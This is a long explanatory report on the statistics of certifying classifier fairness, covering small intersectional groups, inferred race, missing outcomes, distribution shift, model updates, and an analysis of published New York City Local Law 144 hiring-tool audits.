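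Cherian and Candès tested the method on a regression model, bounding its average error on 55 overlapping ranges of the input. With 1,600 records, the rescaled bounds certified 74 percent of the ranges that met the looser of two error limits, compared with 38 percent for the simple version. With 100 records, the rescaled bounds certified only 15 percent. All the rescaled bounds were supposed to hold together in 90 percent of trials, but they did so in 84 percent with 100 records, 81 percent with 200 and 88 percent with 1,600. The shortfall in small samples matters for a certificate, although Cherian and Candès call it minimal. With 200 records, at least one bound was wrong in 19 percent of trials, almost twice the intended 10 percent.

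The less strict standard for flagging violators limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flags that are false. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the auditor calculates a p-value for each group and sorts them from smallest to largest. With 13 groups and a permitted rate of 10 percent, the auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.10/13, the next with 0.20/13 and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is below its limit and flags that group and every group before it. In tests on census data, the average share of false flags was at most 4.5 percent.

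Cherian and Candès applied it to COMPAS, using records of 6,781 defendants in 48 overlapping groups. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average. A false positive is a person whom COMPAS labelled high-risk but who did not reoffend. The procedure flagged nearly every group of people under 25, a pattern that an audit of race alone would miss. It did not certify that the unflagged groups were within the five-point limit.

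Bayesian models can estimate rates in small groups more accurately than the observed rates. However, *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* notes that these models do not support the same statistical analysis as a confidence interval. A certificate based on one would also depend on what the auditor assumed about the group before seeing any data.

### When nobody recorded the group

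Many lenders do not record race, so an auditor may have to guess it from surnames and addresses. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and shrink the measured gap.

Suppose a classifier accepts 40 percent of group 1 and 25 percent of group 0. Its gap is 0.15, and the tolerance is 0.10. Suppose also that a quarter of the people the auditor assigns to each group really belong to the other one, and that these mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's decisions. The measured acceptance rates are then

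0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.3625 and 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.2875.

The measured gap is 0.075, which is half the true gap and comfortably within the tolerance. The auditor would certify this classifier about 34 percent of the time with 1,082 decisions per assigned group and about 98 percent of the time with 10,000, because the extra data make the estimate more precise but leave it centered on 0.075.

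If the auditor knew how often the guesses were wrong, and the errors were unrelated to the decisions, the auditor could correct the measured gap by doubling it. That would also double the sampling error, so the audit would need about four times as many decisions for the same precision. But people's addresses are related to their incomes, and incomes affect whether they get loans, so the measured gap can be wrong by an amount the auditor can't calculate from the error rate alone.

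*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues) deals with this by combining guesses about everyone's group with the true group of a small subset. Each person's probability b of belonging to group 1 typically comes from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census information about surnames and places. The auditor uses these probabilities to calculate two estimates of the gap. The probabilistic estimate divides each person between the groups, so someone with b = 0.75 counts as three quarters of a member of group 1 and one quarter of a member of group 0. The linear estimate is the slope of a regression of the decisions on b.

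For example, suppose half the applicants live in area A, where 75 percent belong to group 1, and half live in area B, where 25 percent do. The classifier accepts applicants at the following rates.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 42.5% | 32.5% | 40% |
| Area B | 37.5% | 27.5% | 30% |

Across both areas, the classifier accepts 41.25 percent of group 1 and 28.75 percent of group 0, so the true gap is 0.125. The auditor sees only the last column. The probabilistic estimate is

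(0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.30) − (0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.30) = 0.05,

and the linear estimate is

(0.40 − 0.30) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.20.

The true disparity lies between the two estimates here, and Elzayn and colleagues prove that it always does under two conditions. First, among people with the same b, members of group 1 must on average have the higher acceptance rate. Second, within each group, people with a higher b must on average be more likely to be accepted. Both conditions hold in the table. If both relationships run the other way, the two estimates swap places as lower and upper bounds. The auditor checks the conditions on the small subset of people whose groups are known.

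An auditor who relied on the probabilistic estimate alone would certify this classifier, even though it breaks the limit. An auditor who used both estimates would know only that the gap is between 0.05 and 0.20, and so couldn't tell whether it is within a tolerance of 0.10.

Collecting more applicants without recording their groups would reduce the sampling error in each estimate, but not the uncertainty about who belongs to which group, which is why the two estimates differ. Even if the auditor knew the acceptance rate in each area exactly, the estimates would still be 0.05 and 0.20. Without the two conditions, the rates of 40 and 30 percent would be compatible with any gap from −0.40 to 0.60, depending on which people in each area the classifier accepted.

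In tests on voter records and COMPAS data, Elzayn and colleagues got bounds up to 5.5 times tighter than those of earlier methods. Their improvement depends on the subset with known groups, which they assume comes from the same population as everyone else, but people who volunteer their race in a survey may not be typical. If the subset is small, the auditor may also be wrong about whether the conditions hold, and the false-certification rate has to allow for that. If the subset is random and large enough (1,082 people from each group in the lender's case), the auditor can ignore the guesses and run an ordinary audit on the subset.

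### When only accepted people have outcomes

The missing outcomes of refused applicants affect measures that compare error rates, but not the gap in acceptance rates, which depends only on decisions.

The true positive rate, for instance, is the share of people who would repay that the lender accepts. Suppose the lender accepts 35 percent of group 1 and 90 percent of them repay. Accepted people who repay then make up 31.5 percent of the group. If half of the refused people would also have repaid, the true positive rate is

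0.315 / (0.315 + 0.65 × 0.5) ≈ 0.49.

If none of them would have, it is 1, and if all of them would have, it is 0.33. The lender's records are compatible with all three figures, however many applicants they cover. One outcome-based measure, the share of accepted people who repay, avoids this problem because it depends only on outcomes that the lender sees.

*Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback* (Das, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) lets the auditor obtain missing outcomes by having the lender make loans it would have refused. Examining a refused applicant's details costs a fixed amount, c₁. If the lender then grants the loan, a default costs a further c₂, usually much more than c₁, while repayment adds no cost. The auditor must decide whether the largest difference between groups in true or false positive rates is within a tolerance or exceeds it by more than ε.

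The obvious method is to lend to every refused applicant until there are enough repayers and defaulters from each group. Their improvement, RS-Audit, studies one group at a time and skips applicants from the others, whose group the auditor can see for free. Apart from logarithmic factors, its cost is at most the sum, over both groups and both outcomes, of

(c₁ × share refused + c₂ × share refused who would default) / (share with that outcome × ε²),

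where all the shares are within the group. They prove that in the worst case no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors, even with two groups and a tolerance of zero. A rare outcome makes the audit expensive, because the auditor has to go through many applicants to find enough people with it.

On census income data and law school records, RS-Audit cost about half as much as the obvious method, roughly as expected with two groups, since each search can skip the other group's applicants. The experiments stopped each search after finding between 5 and 1,000 people with the required outcome, far fewer than the theoretical guarantee requires. With two groups, ε = 0.05 and a 5 percent chance of error, the auditor must find about 1.3 million people with each outcome in each group. RS-Audit with its guarantee is therefore impractical for any ordinary lender, and the experiments do not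 show the error rate of the version that stops earlier.

Das and colleagues also have a method for cases where applicants' features follow a known type of distribution, such as a bell curve, for each group and outcome. The auditor learns these distributions mostly from past loans, then uses them to predict whether refused applicants would repay. The number of bad loans the method requires does not grow as ε shrinks. On the census data, it required far fewer bad loans than RS-Audit and always reached the right verdict, although the data had not been chosen to fit the assumption. Its estimates were slightly less accurate than RS-Audit's.

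An auditor can also estimate missing outcomes without making any loans. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a method by Gao and Gronsbell that combines labelled and unlabelled audit data by imputing outcomes. In lending, only accepted applicants have recorded outcomes. The auditor would therefore have to assume that refused applicants would have repaid at similar rates to accepted applicants with similar features, and could not confirm this from the lender's own records.

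### When the auditor has only totals

Sometimes a company publishes only how many people in each group its classifier selected. In *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics*, Sabato and Yom-Tov (2026) show that an auditor can use such totals to prove a classifier unfair without access to the classifier or any individual's record. For each group, the auditor needs its share of the population, the share of its members the classifier selects, and the share who actually have the characteristic the classifier is meant to detect. For example, a health insurer might publish how many people in each state it labels at risk of diabetes, while the government publishes how many have the disease.

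Fairness here means equalized odds, which requires all groups to have the same false positive and false negative rates. Unfairness is the smallest share of the population that the classifier must be treating differently from a common baseline.

One of their examples has two regions of equal size. In the left region, 30 percent of people are actually positive and the classifier selects 50 percent. In the right region, both figures are 70 percent. The classifier could misclassify as few as 10 percent of people overall, but only if all its mistakes are false positives in the left region, which would be unfair. If it is fair, meaning that its false positive and false negative rates are the same in both regions, these totals require a false positive rate of 35 percent and a false negative rate of 15 percent. It then misclassifies 25 percent of people. So if the company shows that its error rate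 is below 25 percent, it also shows that its classifier is unfair.

With many groups, the totals can show that a classifier is unfair even when its accuracy is unknown. Each group supplies one equation, and a fair classifier must satisfy all of them with the same two error rates. Some pair of error rates usually fits two groups, but usually no pair fits fifty states. Sabato and Yom-Tov tested their lower bound on more than 800 classifiers built from census data, grouping people by the state where they worked. The median bound was 48 percent of the true unfairness for linear classifiers and 23 percent for decision trees.

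A lower bound above zero proves a violation of equalized odds if the totals are accurate. If the totals come from a sample, the bound must exceed what sampling error could produce. To certify compliance, an auditor would need an upper bound on the unfairness, because the lower bound can be zero even when a lender violates equalized odds. Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each would repay. A lender accepts exactly the people in group 1 who would repay, but a random half of group 0. The totals for the two groups are identical, so the lower bound is zero, yet by Sabato and Yom-Tov's measure the lender treats a quarter of the population unfairly.

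Demographic parity is different because it compares acceptance rates, which the auditor can calculate from each group's totals. An auditor who knows that the lender accepted 720 of 2,000 people in group 1 and 620 of 2,000 in group 0 can run the whole equivalence test, and would certify the lender at a tolerance of 0.10. Percentages alone would not be enough, because the auditor needs the counts to calculate the sampling error. The auditor also has to trust that the lender counted every applicant, assigned them to the right groups and used the same version of the classifier throughout.

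## Does the certificate still hold after the model or the applicants change?

A certificate assumes the audited system is the one in use and the applicants still resemble those in the audit sample. If the applicants change, the disparity can change by no more than the applicant population has, so an auditor can allow for a change of known size. If the lender changes the classifier, an ordinary certificate gives no assurance about the new classifier.

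### When the applicants change

Suppose the lender keeps its classifier, but different people start to apply. Let p₁ and p₀ be the two groups' acceptance rates at the time of the audit, and q₁ and q₀ their rates now. The classifier accepts applicants whose features fall in a certain set, so a group's acceptance rate is the share of its applicants in that set.

The total-variation shift in a group, s, is the largest change in the share of its applicants in any set of features. It is also the smallest share of the old applicants that one would have to replace to get the new population. The accepted applicants are one such set, so

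|q₁ − p₁| ≤ s₁ and |q₀ − p₀| ≤ s₀.

The gap changes by (q₁ − p₁) − (q₀ − p₀), which means

|new gap − old gap| ≤ s₁ + s₀.

A compliant classifier therefore still complies if s₁ + s₀ is no larger than its margin.

The lender's margin is 0.05, so a 2.5 percent shift in each group can use it up. Suppose that out of every 1,000 applicants in group 1, 25 people the classifier would refuse stop applying and 25 it would accept take their place, while the opposite happens in group 0. The acceptance rates become 0.375 in group 1 and 0.275 in group 0, and the gap reaches 0.10.

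This is the worst case. If the newcomers replaced typical applicants instead, the gap would reach 0.10 only after about 5.3 percent of each group had changed. If a recession lowered both acceptance rates by five points, s₁ and s₀ would each be at least 0.05, but the gap would stay the same.

Some changes don't affect the gap. If group 0 grew from 10 to 20 percent of applicants, the gap would stay the same as long as the mix of people within each group did. The gap also stays the same if borrowers with the same features start to default more often, because the classifier's decisions depend only on the features, though differences in error rates could change.

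The auditor can allow for shifts of up to 0.01 in each group by certifying the lender against a limit of 0.08 instead of 0.10. This cuts the margin to 0.03 and raises the sample from 1,082 decisions per group to about 3,005. Allowing for shifts of up to 0.02 in each group raises it to 27,049 decisions per group. The auditor has to guess how large the shift will be, because decisions about past applicants contain no information about who will apply next year.

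*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) instead measures shifts by Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far people's features move as well as how many people change.

A fairness limit may not hold when a model is applied to a new population. In census data analyzed in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), two methods meant to keep a disparity in error rates at a target level exceeded that level in every US state held out for testing. A method designed for shifts between populations stayed closest to the target. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* recommends that anyone who applies one population's threshold to another justify doing so. A lender with a certificate from one city would need a new audit, or a good argument that the certificate still holds, before relying on it in another.

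### When the company changes the model

A random sample shows what one classifier does on average. Yan and Zhang point out that a company could keep every answer it gave during the audit and change its decisions about everyone else, for example to increase its profits. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate would still be accurate after any such change. The auditor must choose a set of queries S and an estimate D̂ such that

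|D(h) − D̂| ≤ ε

for every classifier h in a known class that gives the same answers on S as the audited one.

This can require far more queries than estimating the current gap. In their example, group 1 has n equally common types of applicant. The classifier refuses everyone in group 0 and may accept any combination of the group 1 types, so the gap is the share of those types it accepts. About 24 random queries usually estimate this gap to within 0.25.

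Now suppose that the audited classifier refuses everyone, and that the auditor has asked about k types. The company could switch to a classifier that accepts all the others, so the gap after the audit could be anything from 0 to (n − k)/n. The auditor's best estimate is the midpoint, which could be wrong by (n − k)/(2n). Keeping this error to at most ε requires

k ≥ (1 − 2ε)n.

With 10,000 types, the auditor must query about 5,000 of them when ε = 0.25 and 9,000 when ε = 0.05. Estimating the current gap with ε = 0.05 takes about 600 random queries.

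The guarantee takes fewer queries when the class of classifiers is smaller. For a finite class, Yan and Zhang prove that the number of queries is at most of order (1/ε²) times the logarithm of the number of classifiers. With a million classifiers and ε = 0.05, that is about 5,500, ignoring an unknown constant. Their best deterministic method always chooses the query that minimises the number of further queries needed in the worst case. It stops when all classifiers consistent with the answers so far have gaps within 2ε of each other. Finding these queries is computationally intractable under a standard assumption, so they also give a practical randomised method that needs more queries by logarithmic factors.

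After an update, the auditor can check whether the guarantee still applies by repeating the same queries. If any answer has changed, the guarantee no longer applies, even though the new model may still meet the limit. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* argues that this is too restrictive for general use. The queries needed to determine the disparity often come close to determining the whole model, so a company that has to keep all its answers the same can hardly change the model.

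### Audits that allow updates

In that paper, Ajarra and Basu have the company tell the auditor which models it might switch to. The auditor needs to know the current model's decisions on a random sample of people, but not what kind of model it is. The auditor then looks for permitted models with the same gap as the current one.

In a weak audit, the auditor only has to find one model whose gap is within ε of the current model's. In a strong audit, the auditor has to find all such models, a set called the prospect class, and exclude every other model. No finite sample can guarantee this exactly, because models just inside and just outside the set can produce practically the same data. The paper's theorem that a finite sample is enough for any finite list of models therefore needs an exception for borderline cases.

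The definition can also exclude improvements. If the lender's gap is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, a new model with no gap is outside the prospect class. An auditor who only needs to enforce a limit could instead accept any model with a gap below that limit.

The sample size a weak audit needs depends on the SP dimension of the permitted models (SP stands for statistical parity, another name for demographic parity). Like the VC dimension, it measures how many different patterns of decisions the models can produce, but it counts patterns as the same if they discriminate between the groups in the same way. For example, straight-line classifiers with two features can accept or refuse three suitably placed applicants in all eight possible combinations. If two applicants are from one group and the third is from the other, Ajarra and Basu count only five distinct patterns. The SP dimension is the base-2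 logarithm of this number, about 2.3, while the VC dimension is 3.

They prove that a weak audit needs at least on the order of SP/ε² decisions. If a share r of the sample comes from group 1, their method needs at most on the order of

32 / (r(1 − r)ε²) × max{ln(2/α), 2 × SP × ln(32e/ε²)}

decisions in total, where α is the permitted chance of failure. For the straight-line classifiers, with equal groups, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, this comes to about 2.5 million. The true requirement may be far lower, but an auditor who wanted to rely on this bound could not audit any ordinary lender.

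They prove that neither kind of audit is possible if the permitted models have infinite VC dimension. The auditor can still measure the current model's gap, which requires estimating only two acceptance rates. The auditor needs the extra data to judge models the company has not yet deployed.

The company must therefore specify the permitted updates before the audit, in terms as specific as "logistic regression on these eight features" rather than "whichever model performs best." The auditor must also be able to run the permitted models on the sampled applicants, which requires more than a record of each applicant's group and the decision they received.

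Ajarra and Basu tested the method on COMPAS and on student performance data. They started with a logistic regression, which the company could replace with either a small neural network or a random forest. They then drew a limited number of models from each permitted class and checked which had the same gap as the original. With 1,000 records, the estimated share of matching models was within 0.005 of the true share in all four cases.

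The estimates of the gap were less impressive, with errors of 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on the student data, although the text describes the errors as consistently below 0.005. A plain random sample of 500 decisions from each group has an average error of about 0.025 when acceptance rates are near one half. The experiments therefore show that an auditor can sort candidate updates using one sample, but they do not show that the method needs fewer decisions than an ordinary audit.

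### Did the update make things better or worse?

Ceross and Zhu study how an auditor can tell whether updating a model has increased or reduced disparity. The auditor keeps a frozen copy of the original model and runs both versions on the same fresh records in each of ten periods. In each period, the auditor measures each version's absolute gap in true positive or false positive rates, which requires records that include outcomes. The auditor then subtracts the frozen model's gap from the updated model's and averages the ten differences.

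To get a 95 percent interval, the auditor repeatedly resamples the records, keeping each person's two predictions together, and recalculates the average difference each time. The percentile interval contains the middle 95 percent of the results. The "basic" interval is its mirror image around the original estimate, so it has the same width but may cover different values. The auditor declares a reduction or an increase only if the whole interval is more than half a percentage point from zero in that direction. If the whole interval is within half a point of zero, the auditor calls the change negligible, and any other result is inconclusive.

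If a group has no records with the relevant outcome in a period when the models may differ, the auditor declares the data insufficient and reports the widest interval that is logically possible. For true positive rates, this would happen if nobody sampled from group 0 had repaid.

The table shows how often percentile intervals led to the correct verdict in one simulated setting, where one group made up a fifth of the population and the company retrained its model on a fixed schedule.

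| Records per period | Correct verdict, true positive rates | Correct verdict, false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 3.9% | 67.2% |
| 5,000 | 29.8% | 76.4% |
| 20,000 | 56.6% | 85.5% |

Even with 200,000 records over the ten periods, the auditor correctly classified the change in true positive rates in little more than half of the audits. Most of the rest were inconclusive.

Switching to basic intervals gave more verdicts but less reliable ones. In 2,000 audits with 1,250 records per period, correct verdicts on true positive rates rose from 78 to 376, and wrong ones rose from 3 to 43. In 13 audits, the auditor would have announced a reduction that had not happened. A method with guaranteed 95 percent coverage made no errors in these simulations, but it never reached a verdict at this sample size.

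Part of the error comes from using absolute gaps, which tend to be overestimated in small samples, including pilots. Suppose the frozen model has no gap and the updated one has a gap of five points, with 500 relevant records from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period. The frozen model's estimated gap is then about two points, so the estimated increase averages only about three points instead of five. Averaging over more periods narrows the interval around three points without correcting the error. In this case, percentile intervals contained the true change only 12 percent of the time.

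An auditor of acceptance rates can avoid much of this difficulty, because every sampled applicant counts towards the estimate. If both versions of the model clearly favour the same group, the auditor can compare signed gaps, which don't have this bias. The auditor may not need to compare the versions, since an update that raises the lender's gap from 0.05 to 0.06 still keeps it within a limit of 0.10.

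### Re-auditing, monitoring or restricting updates

The simplest policy is to audit every new version. For the lender, this takes 1,082 new decisions per group each time, or 10,820 per group for ten versions. Each audit has its own 5 percent chance of passing a version that violates the limit.

The auditor can save data by testing every version of the model on the same secret set of past applications. If the lender fixes all ten versions in advance, 2,044 applications per group are enough to limit the chance of any false certificate to 5 percent and give each version an 80 percent chance of passing. If the lender sees each verdict before designing the next version, the auditor has to allow for every version that any sequence of verdicts could lead to. There are at most 1,023 of these versions, which raises the requirement to about 3,900 applications per group. The auditor must be able to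 run the classifier without showing the applications to the lender, and must replace the set when the applicants change.

Monitoring suits a company with a steady flow of decisions. The auditor can use the betting method to check after every decision for evidence that the gap is above the limit. Suppose an update raises the lender's gap to 0.15 and the auditor starts betting then. With a well-chosen bet, the alarm takes about 1,050 pairs of decisions on average. If the gap rises only to 0.11, it takes about 26,000. An auditor who started betting before the update will usually take longer, because the earlier decisions will have reduced the betting wealth. Restarting the bets regularly avoids this delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. A period without alarms does not renew the certificate, because a violation may not have produced enough evidence yet.

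Restricting updates requires the least data per update. If an update changes the decisions for a share c₁ of group 1 and c₀ of group 0, the gap moves by at most c₁ + c₀. The auditor can therefore certify the original classifier against a limit of 0.08 and allow only updates for which c₁ + c₀ is below 0.02. To check an update, the lender runs the original and new versions on fresh applications. If no decision changes in 185 applications from each group, the auditor can be 97.5 percent confident that the update is small enough. To keep the combined error rate within 5 percent, the original audit must also have an error rate of 2.5 percent. That audit needs about 3,816 decisions per group.

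This rule allows little more than bug fixes. An update that changes one decision in 1,000 in each group would fail the check about 31 percent of the time. The lender must also compare each version with the one the auditor certified, not with the previous version, because a series of small changes can add up to a large one.

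## What can the hiring audits now being published support?

New York City bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and employers must publish the results. The published audits give selection rates for applicants whose race and sex the employer knew. Some cover enough people to certify a limit on the impact ratio for future applicants, provided the tool and the applicant pool stay the same. Many do not, because the categories are small, the employer doesn't know many applicants' race, or the audit used artificial applicants.

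### What auditors must calculate

The law, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023. It covers tools that score, rank or sort candidates, if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The detailed requirements are in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An auditor must:

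1. Calculate each category's selection rate. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor calculates the scoring rate, which is the share of the category that scores above the median of the whole sample.
2. Divide each rate by the highest category's rate to get the impact ratio.
3. Do this for the two sexes, for seven categories of race or ethnicity, and for the 14 combinations of the two.
4. Report how many people the calculations omit because their sex or race is unknown.

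The employer must publish the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio for every category. An auditor may omit the ratio for a category with less than 2 percent of the data, but must justify the omission and still give the category's size and rate.

The rule sets no minimum sample size or pass mark and does not require confidence intervals. Its only statistical condition concerns "test data", meaning any data that did not come from real use of the tool. An employer may rely on test data if it has too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit". The department does not define this phrase, which is hard to interpret because significance is a property of a result, not of a dataset. If a tool has no disparity, an audit should usually find nothing significant, however many people it covers. In the department's examples, one agency's six months of data are not enough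 and one employer's three years are, but the examples don't give the number of applicants.

### How precise is an impact ratio?

In an audit of 5,000 people, the smallest category that the auditor must include has 100 members. Suppose the tool selects 20 of them, and the highest category's rate is also 20 percent, so the ratio is 1. Even if the auditor knew the highest rate exactly, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio would be

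√(0.80 / 20) = 0.2.

The 95 percent interval for the ratio would then run from about 0.68 to 1.48.

With a category this small, comparing the observed ratio with 0.8 is unreliable. A tool with a true ratio of 1 would fall below 0.8 about 13 percent of the time, while a tool with a true ratio of 0.7 would reach 0.8 about 32 percent of the time. The category would need about 500 members to give an 80 percent chance of certifying a ratio of at least 0.8, with the usual false-certification rate of 5 percent. If the category makes up 2 percent of the data, the audit would have to cover 25,000 people to include that many.

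One of the department's examples has the same problem. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men, which gives a ratio of 0.789, the only ratio in the example below 0.8. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.44 to 1.40. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 women, the ratio would have been 0.90.

With many categories, at least one ratio will often fall below 0.8 even if the tool treats everyone alike. If there are 14 categories of 119 people each, and the true rate is 50 percent in all of them, this will happen in about nine audits out of ten. It happens because the auditor divides by the highest observed rate, which is usually high partly by luck.

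### What employers have published

In *Auditing the Audits*, the largest study of these audits, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every one they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each concerning one tool and one type of job.

Of the audits reviewed, 53 percent had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is weak evidence that the tools break the four-fifths rule, since sampling error alone could produce many such ratios. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women, which usually involves larger groups. In 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four fifths of a white group's. The other 59 percent showed no clear pattern, as one would expect if many of the low ratios were due to chance. Real disparities could also produce these results, and a reader can't tell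 the difference from ratios without intervals.

About 75 percent of the reports used historical data, 16 percent used test data, and the remaining 9 percent were unclear about which type they used. Some of the test data could not have revealed anything about the tool. In one audit, the scores came from a random number generator, and in another the data produced the same selection rate for every group.

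Historical data can also mislead, because the rule lets an auditor combine data from several employers. Suppose one employer selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, and another of the same size does the reverse. The combined ratio is 1, although each employer has a ratio of 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. They also found that different employers had posted audits with identical results, so the 116 audits are not all independent.

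Two groups can also have equal scoring rates but very different interview rates, because few employers advance everyone who scores above the median. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same median, but one group's standard deviation is 1 and the other's is 0.8. Their scoring rates are equal, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only people who score at least 1.5 above the median, it interviews 6.7 percent of the first group and 3.0 percent of the second, for a ratio of 0.45. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities at all points in the distribution of scores.

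### Missing race and sex

In 83 percent of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several it lacked this information for far more people than it had it for. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that everyone with missing information belonged to the same group. If x people are missing, and the tool selected s of the group's n known members, the group's true selection rate lies between

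s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

In the department's example, 41 applicants are known to be Native American, and the tool selects 18 of them. Another 250 people have an unknown sex or race. Because of this missing data, the Native American selection rate could be anywhere from 6 to 92 percent, and its ratio to the white rate from 0.12 to 1.78. The ordinary 95 percent interval for that ratio, which allows only for sampling error, is 0.60 to 1.21.

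Under this assumption, 70 percent of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. Both figures show what share of the published ratios could be below 0.8 given the missing data, not how many tools have a true ratio below 0.8.

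A larger audit does not solve this problem if the share of missing data stays the same. Eightfold AI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports an audit of the company's Matching Model under the headline "We passed". The audit covered 1,247,002 Hispanic women, so the sampling error in their scoring rate is less than a tenth of a percentage point. But Eightfold AI excluded 85,587,944 candidate records because the person's race or ethnicity was unknown. If the people who disclosed their race differ from those who did not, the resulting error could be much larger than the sampling error.

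### Who publishes, and who checks

Few employers post audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) searched employers' websites and identified 13 different audit reports. *New Research*, Consumer Reports' account of the search, gives a slightly different count of 14 reports, plus 12 notices to applicants, among 267 employers. A missing audit does not prove a violation, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their software.

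The 13 reports contained 386 impact ratios, and 96 percent of them were above 0.8. The share for hiring tools in general may be lower. Consumer Reports explains that the researchers suspected employers were more likely to post favourable audits, since a lawyer may consider breaking the publication rule less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. If so, the posted audits are a selected sample, like the models a developer keeps after measuring the gaps of many.

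New York City has not checked the posted audits carefully. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city department responsible for enforcement had found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

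Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new Research and Analytics Division and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. The law firm advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the City Council also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

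The Justice Department's conclusion that the federal Uniform Guidelines are unlawful does not remove the city's requirement. The city's department described its calculations as consistent with those Guidelines, but the city's rule contains its own formula for the impact ratio. Stricter enforcement would not add confidence intervals to the audits, because the rule does not require them.

### PwC's audit

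PwC's *Independent Bias Audit* (2026) gives enough information to calculate intervals. PwC supplied 95,715 records of job applications from June 2025 to April 2026. For each part of the audit, the table compares the groups with the lowest ratios to the group with the highest selection rate.

| Groups compared | Selection rates | Impact ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian applicants and applicants of two or more races | 70.3% and 86.2% | 0.815 | 0.804 to 0.826 |
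| Asian men and white men | 70.4% and 86.6% | 0.813 | 0.805 to 0.821 |
| Asian women and white men | 70.0% and 86.6% | 0.808 | 0.799 to 0.817 |

If the applications are independent and future ones resemble them, an auditor could certify that the ratios for the five racial categories in the audit are at least 0.8. The comparison closest to that limit is the first in the table, and the lower end of its 90 percent interval is 0.806.

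The auditor could not certify the same limit for the combinations of race and sex. Asian women narrowly pass compared with white men, with a 90 percent lower limit of 0.8001. But a certificate also has to allow for men of two or more races having the highest true rate, because their observed rate is almost the same as white men's. There are only 2,520 of them, so comparing Asian women with them is less precise and gives a lower limit of 0.797.

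The selection rates of Asian applicants and applicants of two or more races differ by 0.16, with a 90 percent interval of about 0.15 to 0.17. If the limit applied to this gap instead of the ratio, the result would prove a violation under the lender's tolerance of 0.10. The ratio looks better because most applicants pass, but Asian applicants are more than twice as likely to be turned down (29.7 percent compared with 13.8 percent).

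Repeat applications and missing records could undermine even the certificate for race. The same person may have applied more than once, and repeat applications with the same result add little information. If every person had applied three times and got the same result each time, the lower limit for Asian applicants would fall just below 0.8. The race table also omits 12,357 of the original records, and adding 780 rejected Asian applicants, with no more accepted ones, would bring the ratio down to 0.8. PwC removed incomplete applications and those flagged for manual review, and left out people whose category was unknown, but it does not give a separate count for each group.

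It is also unclear which decisions the audit measured. PwC had not yet deployed the tool, and PwC describes the data as historic applications, each with an outcome showing whether it passed. The ratios apply to the tool if the auditor ran it on those old applications, but not if the outcomes came from PwC's earlier hiring process.

### An audit with artificial applicants

BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) covers Eightfold AI's AI Interviewer, which interviews candidates aloud and scores a transcript of their answers. The audit's comparison by sex used real candidates, 1,250 men and 395 women. Women had an impact ratio of 0.99, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.93 to 1.06, so the data comfortably support a ratio of at least 0.8.

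However, BABL AI counted people who scored at or above the median, while the city's rule counts only those above it. About 75 percent of candidates scored at or above the median. No more than half can score above it, so at least a quarter scored exactly the median. If that group was not evenly split between men and women, the rule's definition would give a different ratio.

Eightfold had too little real data on race, so it had a language model play the candidates. The artificial candidates were given 12 personas, such as "anxious" and "evasive", and only their names indicated race. Each of the seven racial categories had 238 artificial candidates. The lowest impact ratio was 0.963, and the usual formula gives it a 95 percent interval of about 0.85 to 1.09.

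This interval provides little information about real applicants. The seven scoring rates were all between 65.1 and 67.6 percent, and seven independent samples of this size would be that similar only about 0.2 percent of the time. The categories probably contained much the same interviews with different names. Such a test can show whether a name changes the score, but not whether real applicants from different groups get different scores, for example because the speech-to-text system misunderstands some accents more often. Running more artificial interviews would narrow the interval but provide no more evidence about such differences.

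BABL AI warned readers about the artificial data, but still gave the audit an overall "PASS". This verdict means Eightfold's testing met the auditor's criteria, and does not certify that the impact ratio is at least 0.8. Under those criteria, a company with a ratio below 0.8 has to justify it based on the possible sources of the disparity. The criteria also call for an uncertainty analysis, but the published tables for sex, race and age contain no intervals.

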